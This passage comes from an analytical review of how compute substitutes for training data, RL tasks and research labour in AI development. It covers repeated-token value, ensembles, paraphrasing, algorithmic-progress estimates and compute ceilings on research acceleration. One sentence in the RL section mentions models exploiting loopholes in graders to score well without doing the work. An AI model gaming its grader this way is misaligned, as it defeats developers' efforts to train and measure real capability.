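Lovelace and colleagues then trained the model that each law picks out as best for a given budget. These are their results for 500 million unique tokens. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.)

| Law the developer follows | Best run at $10^{19}$ FLOP | Perplexity | Best run at $2\times10^{19}$ FLOP | Perplexity |
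|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann's, ignoring repetition | 390M parameters, 8 passes | 18.95 | 700M parameters, 10 passes | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff's | 550M parameters, 6 passes | 18.65 | 950M parameters, 7 passes | 19.34 |
| Lovelace's | 700M parameters, 5 passes | 18.48 | 2.2B parameters, 3 passes | 17.73 |

In the first two rows, twice the compute produced a worse model. At the smaller budget, the three results are close, and a single run of each is weak evidence for ranking them. The gap at the larger budget is hard to attribute to chance.

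In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues advised using smaller models and more passes over the data. Lovelace and colleagues traced the later reversal of this advice to the constants in the underlying loss formula, which Muennighoff and colleagues had fitted to Hoffmann's data instead of their own. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation in the 2023 runs that made a single pass. Constants fitted to those runs explained 99%, and with them even the 2023 law favours larger models and fewer passes.

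In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repeated data without assuming a formula for it. They trained models of each size on different amounts of fresh text, then used the results to estimate how much fresh text would match the loss of a run that repeated its data. Their main experiments covered models of 23 to 361 million parameters and up to 16 passes through the data. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh tokens after four or five passes in runs that processed up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in runs that processed 300 tokens per parameter.

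Earlier studies disagreed about how model size affects the harm from repeating data because they held different quantities fixed. That harm depends on the number of extra passes times parameters per unique token. When every model had 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. When unique text grew in proportion to model size, the best number on web text stayed near 4 from 23 million parameters to 1.2 billion. A forecaster can therefore assume a constant number of passes if the supply of unique text keeps up with model size, but it is uncertain whether it will.

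When the supply of unique text is fixed, Chai and Xiong find that model size and the number of passes over the data should grow together until the loss stops improving. For 500 million unique tokens, that point is 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, and any further compute within the range they tested raises the predicted loss. Lovelace and colleagues still saw gains at 2.2 billion parameters on the same amount of text. The two findings are compatible because the larger model processed fewer tokens than it had parameters, which is far outside the range Chai and Xiong tested. Chai and Xiong also trained without weight decay, which matters a great deal when data is repeated.

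Token counts don't capture all the harm that repeating data can do. Repeating each portion of the text several times in a row, rather than once per pass, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Repetition hurt performance more on code than on prose. Whether repetition works better than new data can also depend on the stage of training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that repetition does better than more examples for fine-tuning on long written-out reasoning.

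### Larger models and ensembles

Kim and colleagues asked how far a developer with unlimited compute could get on 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual settings, more passes over the text and more parameters soon stopped helping, and a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. With about 30 times the usual weight decay, the loss kept falling as models grew to 1.4 billion parameters, the largest size they tried. Weight decay is the most common form of regularisation (measures against overfitting). It shrinks the parameters slightly at every training step, which makes it harder for a model to memorise its text.

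Several models together can do better than one large one. Kim and colleagues trained ensembles, groups of models that differed only in their random starting points and the order of the data, and averaged each group's predictions. They measured data efficiency as how many times more text the ordinary recipe would need to reach the same loss. The best single model reached 2.09 times, and an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each reached 3.75 times. The headline figure of 5.17 is extrapolated to infinitely many, infinitely large models, so 3.75 is the safer number to use.

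This substitution takes a great deal of compute. Eight passes over 200 million tokens with a model of 1.4 billion parameters take about $1.3\times10^{19}$ FLOP, roughly 1,100 times what a run at 20 tokens per parameter would use on the same text (own calculation). Kim and colleagues found similar gains with up to 1.6 billion tokens and expect them to persist on larger datasets. Chinchilla's training set was almost 900 times the size of the largest they tested.

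*q0* (2026) extends the same approach to a total budget of 256 passes. Its baseline, an ensemble of eight models, reaches a data efficiency of about 10, the new method about 12 and a scaled-up variant 12.9. These multiples are measured against a different reference recipe from Kim's, so q0 does not necessarily get three times as much out of its text as Kim's ensemble did. More tellingly, the new method matches the 256-pass baseline after about 56 passes. The compute needed to replace a given amount of text evidently depends on the training method, which is still improving quickly.

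Kim and colleagues' largest multiple, 17.5, comes from further training of an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three maths benchmarks, against 39.2% for one model trained on the full 73 billion. But the small runs used a better batch size (the amount of text processed between updates) than the large run, which kept the original settings. That change alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. Some of the 17.5 therefore comes from ordinary tuning, which would presumably have helped the large run too.

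Regularisation also changes the best model size and number of passes over the data. In Lovelace and colleagues' experiments, ten times the standard weight decay cut the fitted penalty for repetition by about 70%. It also raised the loss of single-pass runs, so it helps only when text is scarce relative to compute. With 250 million unique tokens and $10^{19}$ FLOP, the best run under standard weight decay had 3 billion parameters and 2 passes, and reached a perplexity of 23.1. The best run under strong weight decay had 1 billion parameters and 6 passes, and reached 20.3. Stronger weight decay thus raised the best number of training tokens per parameter, counting repeats, about ninefold for the same text and compute (own calculation).

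### Text written by models

A developer can also use compute to generate new training text. Kim and colleagues trained an ensemble of eight models on the 200 million tokens, used it to generate text freely, and trained a single new model of 300 million parameters on the real and generated text together. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage and took an eighth as much compute to run. The method also worked with a single model in place of the ensemble. A new model of the same design, trained on the first model's generated text, outperformed the first as long as the real text stayed in the mix. All the human-written information in these runs came from the original corpus, so the improvement came from compute.

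Unlike repetition, paraphrasing relies on a second model. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) compared the two methods for models of 14 to 600 million parameters, using an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters to rewrite each document up to 16 times in formats such as questions and tables. Both methods follow the 2023 formula for effective data, except that $s$ falls as the model grows and as fresh text per parameter increases, instead of staying constant. At 20 fresh tokens per parameter, their constants for repetition put $s$ at roughly 19 for the smallest model and 4 for the largest (own calculation). For paraphrases, $s$ falls faster. Paraphrasing works better than repetition below about 50 million parameters and worse above about 190 million. By extrapolation, Qin and colleagues expect paraphrasing to be ineffective for models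 with 7 billion parameters or more.

Qin and colleagues leave the compute spent on writing the paraphrases out of their budget because it is not part of the training run. Generating a token with their paraphrasing model takes about 3.4 billion FLOP, while training a model of 50 million parameters on that token takes 0.3 billion (own calculation). Writing the text therefore takes over ten times as much compute as training on it in the setting where paraphrasing works best, unless the developer reuses the text for many runs. The forecast for large models should also be treated with caution because it rests on one rather small paraphrasing model. Qin and colleagues cite studies in which rephrased web text sped up pre-training three- to tenfold.

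Chai and Xiong measured the value of repeated tokens directly and found that it rises with tokens per parameter, whereas Qin and colleagues found that it falls. Qin and colleagues inferred the value by working backwards from a fitted formula. When Chai and Xiong tried that on their own runs, they got no consistent trend, because where the loss curve is flat, a tiny error in the loss becomes a large error in the estimated amount of text. Their direct measurements are the better evidence on this, although the two groups also used different regularisation.

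### How the elasticity changes along the way

A count of training tokens now includes both text that people wrote and tokens that developers added by using compute to repeat, sample or paraphrase. If a forecaster records this total as "data", instead of counting only the independent input, unique text ($U$), data will grow in step with compute almost by construction.

The 2023 formula gives the elasticity of substitution between compute and unique text for a model of fixed size. Doubling both the unique text and the tokens processed doubles effective data, so only the number of passes matters. Write $f = D_{\text{eff}}/U$ for the value of the run in multiples of the corpus, and $m = e^{-(R-1)/s}$ for the value of one more repeated token. The marginal product of processing another token is then $m$, and that of another unique token, with the number of tokens processed held constant, is $f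 - Rm$. Applying the definition of $\sigma$ gives

$$\sigma = \frac{s\,(f - Rm)}{R f}$$

The next table uses $s = 14$, the value Lovelace and colleagues fitted to their runs with strong weight decay. The formula explains 95% of the variation among the multi-pass runs in that group (own calculation).

| Passes | Worth in fresh text (multiples of the corpus) | Extra compute to offset 1% less text | Elasticity of substitution |
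|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.06% | 0.37 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.15% | 0.45 |
| 8 | 6.5 | 0.34% | 0.45 |
| 16 | 10.2 | 0.9% | 0.40 |
| 32 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 0.32 |
| 64 | 14.8 | 20% | 0.21 |

The last two rows go beyond the 16 passes in the experiments. A developer can make up for missing text with very little extra compute at four passes, but doing so is close to impossible at 64. The elasticity measures how fast this trade-off worsens, and it falls towards zero, the case of fixed proportions, as the developer repeats the data more. Under the 2026 law, it reaches zero after a finite number of passes, at the point of lowest loss. Another pass then brings no improvement, and the only remedies are more text, a different model size or a better method.

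No single $\sigma$ describes how easily compute substitutes for text. A value estimated when developers made one or two passes over their data would mislead a forecaster about a period when they make twenty. Stronger regularisation and ensembles let developers repeat data more times before the gains run out, but the extra compute this requires is hard to predict.

### Reinforcement learning and the supply of tasks

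In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training examples. Barber and Denain describe the process in Epoch AI's newsletter, drawing on interviews with 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build training environments. A developer supplies a task, such as a bug to fix, and a grader, such as a set of tests. The model attempts the task many times, the grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make successful strategies more likely. One task can yield any number of examples if the developer pays for the attempts.

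The examples carry little information for their length. In pre-training, every token the model predicts comes with a correct answer to learn from. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains that in reinforcement learning, the model may have to generate thousands or even millions of tokens before it gets a result. The result helps only if some attempts at a task do better than others. If all of them fail or all of them succeed, the results don't show which strategies are better. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%. At 2%, a batch of 64 attempts still fails completely about a quarter of the time (own calculation). A developer might also drop a task once the model solves it 70% of the time. As the model improves, more tasks become too easy, so further compute needs harder ones.

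Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, conclude that labs must spend heavily on RL tasks. They assume 64 attempts per task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens, so the compute for each task costs $480 per training run, or $2,400 if a lab uses the task in five runs. A lab that saved money by using a $100 task would then waste a much larger amount on compute. They predicted that within about a year labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task, and that spending on tasks and on compute would rise in proportion. They published the article, which ends with a job advertisement, on the website of Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments and profits if labs believe the argument.

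The numbers need checking, though the interest doesn't make the argument wrong. The $15 is what customers paid for output from xAI's Grok 4. Erdil and colleagues treat it as the true cost because a lab could sell that computing time instead. A lab with idle chips, or one whose prices include a large margin, gives up less by using the time itself. If the real cost were a third of the price, the lifetime figure would be $800.

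If tasks and compute are complements, neglecting either is wasteful, but it doesn't follow that a lab should spend similar amounts on both. The right split depends on their weights in the production function. It stays constant regardless of prices only in the Cobb-Douglas case, where $\sigma = 1$. If $\sigma$ is below 1 and expert labour becomes more expensive relative to compute, the share spent on tasks should rise.

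Barber and Denain's interviewees said the usual price is $200 to $2,000 per task, with $20,000 possible but rare. These prices are the same order of magnitude as the estimated cost of compute per task, though mostly below it. Many of the interviewees sell environments and, like Mechanize, benefit from high prices, so their agreement that quality is essential is weaker evidence than the prices labs pay.

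Total spending looks far more lopsided towards compute. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments in the following year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year. At that rate, the four quarters to September 2026 add up to about $26 billion, so $1 billion would be around 4% of the compute bill (own calculation). The comparison is rough because the $1 billion was a plan and may leave out tasks that Anthropic's own staff write, while the compute figure covers more than reinforcement learning.

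A low share could mean that a few good tasks teach a model a lot, or equally that labs would buy more tasks if they could. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that the hardest part of expanding is maintaining quality, which involves managing the experts who write the tasks and closing loopholes that let a model score well without doing the work. Software can generate tasks in bulk, but Erdil and colleagues expect those tasks to be less varied and to teach less. Measuring how well compute replaces expert-written tasks would require varying the two separately, as Hoffmann and colleagues did with parameters and tokens. Neither Erdil and colleagues nor Barber and Denain report such an experiment.

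## Better algorithms as a multiplier on compute and data

A developer who is short of compute or text can also look for a better training method. Forecasters usually count such an improvement as extra compute, multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute". Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that efficiency grew about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023 and training compute grew about a million-fold, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold.

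On a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute, an algorithmic improvement that acts as a multiplier on compute moves the whole curve left by a fixed distance. This assumes that the new method is worth the same multiple of compute in a tiny run as in the largest one, and that it doesn't change the best mix of inputs. Only some kinds of progress satisfy both assumptions.

### Which input an improvement augments

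Suppose a better method makes each parameter do the work of $a_N$ old ones and each token the work of $a_D$ old ones. Hoffmann's loss formula becomes

$$L = E + \frac{A}{(a_N N)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(a_D D)^{\beta}}$$

The developer now chooses effective parameters $a_N N$ and effective tokens $a_D D$, whose product is $a_N a_D C/6$. This is the old problem with a compute budget $a_N a_D$ times as large. The lowest loss the developer can reach therefore depends only on $a_N a_D C$, which is effective compute. The best ratio of actual tokens to actual parameters, however, depends on which input the method augments. With equal exponents it is

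$$\frac{D^*}{N^*} = \left(\frac{B}{A}\right)^{1/\alpha}\frac{a_N}{a_D}$$

The table shows what follows for an improvement worth $m$ times the compute.

| Kind of progress | Change in the formula | Best ratio of tokens to parameters | Value in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | $a_N = a_D = \sqrt{m}$ | Unchanged | $m$ at every scale |
| Parameter-augmenting | $a_N = m$ | Rises $m$-fold | $m$ at every scale |
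| Data-augmenting | $a_D = m$ | Falls $m$-fold | $m$ at every scale |
| Scale-dependent | $\alpha$ and $\beta$ rise | Moves to a new level, and drifts with compute if the exponents become unequal | Grows with compute |

(If the exponents are unequal to begin with, neutral progress moves the best ratio exactly as far as $m$ times the compute would have.)

If better filtering makes each token as useful as two were before, the best ratio falls from 20 tokens per parameter to 10. A developer who stays at 20 wastes only about 4% of the compute, by the formula for compute lost to a wrong ratio. After a tenfold data-augmenting improvement, staying at 20 would reduce the gain from tenfold to about sixfold (own calculation). So as long as text is plentiful, a forecaster can treat biased progress, which shifts the best ratio, as neutral without much error.

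The bias matters more when text is scarce. If Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens were all the text available and a developer made the model ten times larger, doubling $a_D$ would lower the loss by 0.017, while doubling $a_N$ would lower it by only 0.008 (own calculation, using the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted). At Chinchilla's size, the two would lower the loss by almost the same amount.

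For scale-dependent progress, write the loss above $E$ along the optimal path as $KC^{-a}$ under the old method and $K'C^{-a'}$ under the new one. A run with compute $C$ under the new method matches an old run with $gC$, where

$$g = \left(\frac{K}{K'}\right)^{1/a} C^{\,a'/a - 1}$$

If $a' = a$, $g$ is constant. If the new method has the steeper exponent, $g$ grows without limit as runs get larger, even without further inventions.

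### Separate estimates for parameters and data

Ho and colleagues tried to estimate the two efficiencies from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, using each model's parameter count, dataset size and perplexity on Wikipedia text or the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. In their version of the loss formula, effective parameters and effective data grow exponentially with publication date, at separate rates. Combining the two rates gave a doubling time for effective compute of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to growth by a factor of 2.7 a year, which most people round to 3.

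The central estimates attribute nearly all of this improvement to better use of data. They imply that each parameter became about 6% more effective every year, and each token about 2.5 times as effective (own calculation). But neither rate differs significantly from zero. When Ho and colleagues resampled their data, a higher rate for parameters came with a lower rate for tokens, and only the combination was stable.

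The algebra makes this unsurprising. At the compute-optimal mix, 1% more effective parameters lowers the loss by exactly as much as 1% more effective data. The loss of a model near that mix depends on the sum of the two rates and hardly at all on how the sum divides. Only models far from the best mix could separate them. (Telling biased progress apart from the elasticity of substitution is a more general version of the same difficulty.)

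The estimate is too weak to support the argument of Cunningham and colleagues, who cite it to claim that most progress is data-augmenting and that data will therefore not become a bottleneck. Anson Ho, its first author, wrote in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gains to parameters. The 2024 model also can't distinguish better text from better use of the same text, because both raise $a_D$.

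These data also could not settle whether progress is scale-free. Versions of the statistical model whose exponents changed over time predicted held-out results about as well as the preferred version. A cruder method, which finds later language models that match an older one's performance and compares the compute they used, gave doubling times from about 6 to 15 months, depending on the older model. Ho and colleagues warned against taking the 22,000-fold figure literally, because they had never observed a gain that large between actual models and because some methods probably work only at large scale.

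### Gains that grow with compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the 22,000-fold gain experimentally and found less than a hundredth of it at small scale. They started with a 3.6-million-parameter transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models. They replaced its components with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most changes affected compute by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so the separate steps from an LSTM (the standard design for language before transformers) to a modern transformer multiply to a factor of 21.7, but a direct comparison of the two gave 7.9.

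They then trained both designs at many sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to 20.5 million for LSTMs and 29 million for transformers. The loss above $E$ fell as $C^{-0.067}$ for LSTMs and as $C^{-0.093}$ for transformers. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4. The expression for $g$ implies that the transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute (own calculation).

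Undoing four modifications that developers have made to transformers since 2017 changed the scaling exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the modifications as scale-free. Even this difference would multiply the efficiency gain from the modifications by about 1.7 over five orders of magnitude of compute (own calculation), so the experiments don't quite rule out that they matter more at the frontier.

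The other scale-dependent gain in their account comes from changing the input mix. Developers who followed Kaplan's rule moved further from the best ratio of tokens to parameters as their budgets grew, so switching to Hoffmann's rule helped more in larger runs. Ho and colleagues had estimated this gain at 1.75-fold for models the size of GPT-2 and 4-fold for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. In both accounts, some measured "algorithmic progress" is a one-time gain from developers correcting their input proportions.

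Extrapolated to $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP, the compute frontier that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023, the gains since 2012 are:

| Source of the gain | Multiple of compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, in Kaplan's proportions | 352 |
| Kaplan's proportions to Hoffmann's | 3.7 |
| All scale-free changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

At $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold over eleven years, which works out at 1.3 times a year (own calculation). Cunningham and colleagues summarise the result as progress of about 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier. The 2026 revision by Gundlach and colleagues gives a somewhat lower frontier rate of 2.1 times a year.

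As Anson Ho points out in the Epoch AI essay, the LSTM runs stopped below $10^{17}$ FLOP, so the extrapolation extends about five orders of magnitude beyond them. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed, gives a total multiple between 485 and 35,860, or only 1.8 to 2.6 per year (own calculation). LSTMs might also have scaled better with more tuning, since far fewer people have worked on scaling them. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with compute is much more secure than any of the large multiples.

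The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is the baseline. If a developer trains ever larger mixture-of-experts models with an unchanged recipe, their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year purely because compute grows, while their efficiency relative to ordinary transformers stays at a factor of about two, which means zero progress. A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow but extends the historical efficiency trend would therefore be too optimistic, because part of that trend came from compute growth.

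### Better data counted as better algorithms

Scale dependence does not easily explain why models kept improving over a year when, according to the Epoch AI essay, training compute grew little. Anson Ho thinks better data is an easier explanation. Millidge (2025) had already argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that this holds more generally. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, which Millidge attributes to datasets that are larger and much closer to the tasks developers test. He wants forecasters to model compute, algorithms and data as three separate terms. He argued mainly from experience in the field and admitted he had no detailed evidence, but he proposed testing the claim by training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute.

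Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran a small experiment to separate the gains from data and model recipes. For the years 2019 to 2025, they picked public model recipes, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and public text collections, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained the combinations with up to $10^{19}$ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of loss, which depends on the text. Using the newer data was equivalent to using 12 times the compute (1.51 times a year), and using the newer model recipe was equivalent to using 3.7 times the compute (1.24 times a year).

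These two figures, 12 for data and 3.7 for the new recipe, can't both be shares of one total, because their product is 44 and Patel and Han's joint estimate of 1.57 times a year compounds to only about 15 over six years (own calculation). If the data is counted first and contributes a factor of 12, the recipe contributes 1.25. If the recipe is counted first and contributes 3.7, the data contributes 4. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a model effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. However, gains that add up in scores don't necessarily multiply in compute. Data contributes more in either order, but about 10 times as much in the first and only slightly more in the second.

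Patel and Han give several reasons why the result may not carry over to frontier models. Much work on architectures and optimisers makes very large runs stable enough to finish, a benefit that doesn't show up in small runs. Careful filtering probably helps small models most, since a large model has enough capacity for mediocre text, and strict filtering would mean training it repeatedly on the remaining text. The result also depends on the benchmark. The Pile, a varied collection that includes legal opinions, patents and computer code, did worse than OpenWebText on questions that mostly reward knowledge of ordinary web prose. Patel and Han also did not test synthetic data or expert-written text, which could increase the role of data.

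Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes efficiency gains even harder to measure. According to the Epoch AI essay, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute. This looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency only because the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes from patchy evidence that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold across a broad range of tasks. But distillation helps a developer match an existing model, and does not let the developer of the best model go further with the same compute. Effective compute does not distinguish between these two benefits.

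Anson Ho doubts that data explains all of the progress, because some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast gains. How much data explains at the frontier is unknown. But the overlap between data and algorithms is already a problem for measuring input proportions. A forecaster who counts tokens as data and attributes all unexplained progress to algorithms will count the work of filtering, rewriting and buying text as algorithmic. "Data" and "algorithmic progress" are then not separate inputs, so a stable ratio between them would mean little.

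### How fast efficiency is growing

Most estimates of overall progress are between 3-fold and 10-fold a year, but they measure different things. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 3-fold covers only pre-training. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker obtained a similar figure in 2025, which the Epoch AI essay gives as 3-fold and Cunningham and colleagues give as 3.5-fold.

 

Anson Ho's own guess is 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. It covers all training compute, including post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the main run). He reached it by weighing other estimates, including a median of 16 from Aaron Scher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two more figures near the low end. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4. The other figure, about 3, is estimated from the fall in open-model prices after removing the part due to cheaper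 hardware.

| Estimate | Gain per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.6 | Public recipes and text together, in small runs, 2019–2025 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Known pre-training methods without better data, extrapolated to the frontier, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 3 | Pre-training methods and data quality together, 2012–2023 |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI | 10 | All training, including post-training; a judgement |

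Over three years, growth by a factor of 3 a year compounds to a factor of 27, while growth by a factor of 10 a year compounds to 1,000. Each figure is also highly uncertain. With updated data, the 95% interval for the 2024 estimate runs from 1.5 to 64. The statistical approach assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill has argued that this assumption could badly bias the result, and according to Anson Ho, the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Few developers publish their post-training compute, so even the estimates meant to cover all of training mostly reflect pre-training.

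### Treating algorithms and compute alike

Cunningham and colleagues need to know how much AI capabilities rise when algorithmic efficiency $A$ rises by 1%. Scaling studies instead measure how much capabilities rise with 1% more training compute $T$. If capabilities depend only on the product $A \times T$, the two responses are equal, and the estimate for compute can be used for both. Cunningham and colleagues estimate this response at about 6.5%, measuring capabilities as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

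This step requires scale-free progress. If a method is worth more in larger runs, efficiency depends on the level of capability at which one measures it. At the rates they cite, 1.5-fold a year in small runs and 2.5-fold at the frontier, efficiency grows 2.3 times as fast at the frontier in logarithmic terms (own calculation). A 1% gain measured by retraining a model like GPT-2 would then have corresponded to a gain of about 2.3% in the largest runs. Some of that larger gain would disappear if training compute stopped growing, which is the case they model to test whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration.

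Cunningham and colleagues also assume that algorithmic efficiency multiplies compute when they treat the response of capabilities to efficiency as constant over time. Capabilities have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, which suggests a constant response to compute. This trend suggests a constant response to efficiency only if efficiency multiplies compute. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this caveat and ask for efficiency estimates at several scales, which would allow researchers to measure the two responses separately.

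## Experiments and researchers in the search for better algorithms

Labs find better algorithms largely by trial and error, which takes compute as well as people. A researcher writes code for an idea and tests it on a small model. If the idea improves the model, the lab repeats the test on larger models, and if it improves those too, the lab uses it in the next big training run.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which draws on interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, reports that small experiments mostly require labour and large ones mostly require compute. The main input to a small experiment is the time it takes to write the code. Labs usually remove most of the bugs before a large experiment, so its main input is time on the chips. One interviewee described a backlog of experiments waiting to run. Lourie and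 colleagues cite evidence that experiments, not the final training run, account for most of the cost of developing a model.

Some algorithmic improvements need chips but hardly any training to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 methods used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used in each method's original experiments. Nine of the methods took a negligible number of FLOP. Several of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so a few training steps are enough to test them. ZeRO, which spreads a model's training over many chips, took almost no FLOP to develop, but its inventors needed hardware with the capacity of about 50 H100s.

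### The research equation

Whitfill and Wu's equation for the improvement of algorithms is easier to read as a growth rate. Dividing it by $A$, the level of algorithmic efficiency, and writing $\beta$ for $1-\phi$ gives

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \theta A^{-\beta} F(K,L)^{\lambda}, \qquad F(K,L) = \left(\gamma K^{\rho} + (1-\gamma)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Research effort $F$ again combines experimental compute $K$ and research labour $L$. If gains get harder to find ($\beta > 0$), efficiency $A$ keeps growing at a constant rate only if $F^{\lambda}$ grows as fast as $A^{\beta}$. The ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ determines how fast $F$ must grow. At $r = 1$, a lab must triple its research effort every year to keep tripling efficiency every year.

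Researchers have usually estimated $r$ with a single research input. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates it for the chess program Stockfish, whose developers test every proposed change. With the number of tests as the research input, $r$ is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software, the input is the number of people publishing in the field, and the median estimates are above 1, but not significantly. Each estimate therefore uses either experiments or people to represent all research effort. This is accurate only if the two grew in proportion, so the estimates already assume a fixed input mix.

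### The ceiling when labour is unlimited

Suppose a lab's AI researchers multiply without limit while its experimental compute stays the same. If $\rho$ is negative, the labour term vanishes and research effort approaches a ceiling:

$$F_{\max} = \gamma^{1/\rho}K$$

If today's compute, labour and research effort each equal 1 and the inputs have equal weights, the ceiling on research effort is $2^{-1/\rho}$, which is about 6 at $\rho = -0.4$ and about 30 at $\rho = -0.2$. If $\lambda$ is 1, these ceilings are also multiples of today's pace of progress. The table shows how quickly the lab approaches them (own calculation).

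| Labour, relative to today | Pace at ρ = -0.4 (σ = 0.71) | Pace at ρ = -0.2 (σ = 0.83) | Pace at ρ = 0 (Cobb-Douglas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no ceiling |

The lab needs 17 times today's labour to get halfway to the ceiling if $\rho = -0.4$, and about 14,000 times if $\rho = -0.2$. So a lab would run into the constraint almost at once at the lower value, but at the higher value the constraint might not matter much for years.

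These ceilings also depend on two numbers that get little attention in the debate. One is $\gamma$, the percentage by which research effort rises with 1% more compute at today's mix. If $\gamma$ is two thirds instead of one half, the ceilings fall to 2.8 and 7.6. If it is one third, they rise to 16 and 243. The other is $\lambda$, which is lower when researchers get in each other's way more. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the pace of progress rises only with the square root of effort, and the ceilings with $\gamma$ at one half are 2.4 and 5.7. None of these figures includes $A^{-\beta}$, which slows progress further as the easier ideas run out.

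A newer version of the equation, in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), has a ceiling for a different reason. It divides research into many tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only people can do. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of 0.61, so the human tasks limit how much AI labour can raise output. If AI can do half of the tasks, unlimited AI labour raises research output about sixfold, and if it can do 90%, about 370-fold (own calculation). This ceiling rises as AI becomes more capable, even with no new chips. But compute in this model only runs the AI researchers, and Tadepalli states that it leaves out bottlenecks in experimental compute, so a high ceiling doesn't show whether the chips for experiments would run out first.

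### Borrowing an elasticity from manufacturing

The figure of about 6 is based on an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, which Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* uses this elasticity to conclude that a self-accelerating rise in software efficiency would stop before efficiency had increased tenfold. It offers the elasticity as an example and acknowledges that no good estimate exists for AI research.

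The other evidence in the article is more relevant but vaguer. Among software fields, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, both about 3- to 4-fold a year. This suggests that experiments matter but, as Epoch AI concedes, not that labour couldn't replace them. The article also notes that decades of automating programming have not caused an explosion in research. That is evidence about how research tasks depend on each other, not about whether labour can replace experiments. AI companies have also since begun to report that AI speeds up research, and Tadepalli cites these reports.

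Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), where he estimates that $\rho$ for AI research is most likely between -0.2 and 0. He gives many reasons, some stronger than others.

He is right that the manufacturing figure of 0.7 is a weak guide. Economists estimated such elasticities where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, and here the ratio might change by a factor of thousands. That makes the figure less certain, but it gives no reason to think the true elasticity is higher.

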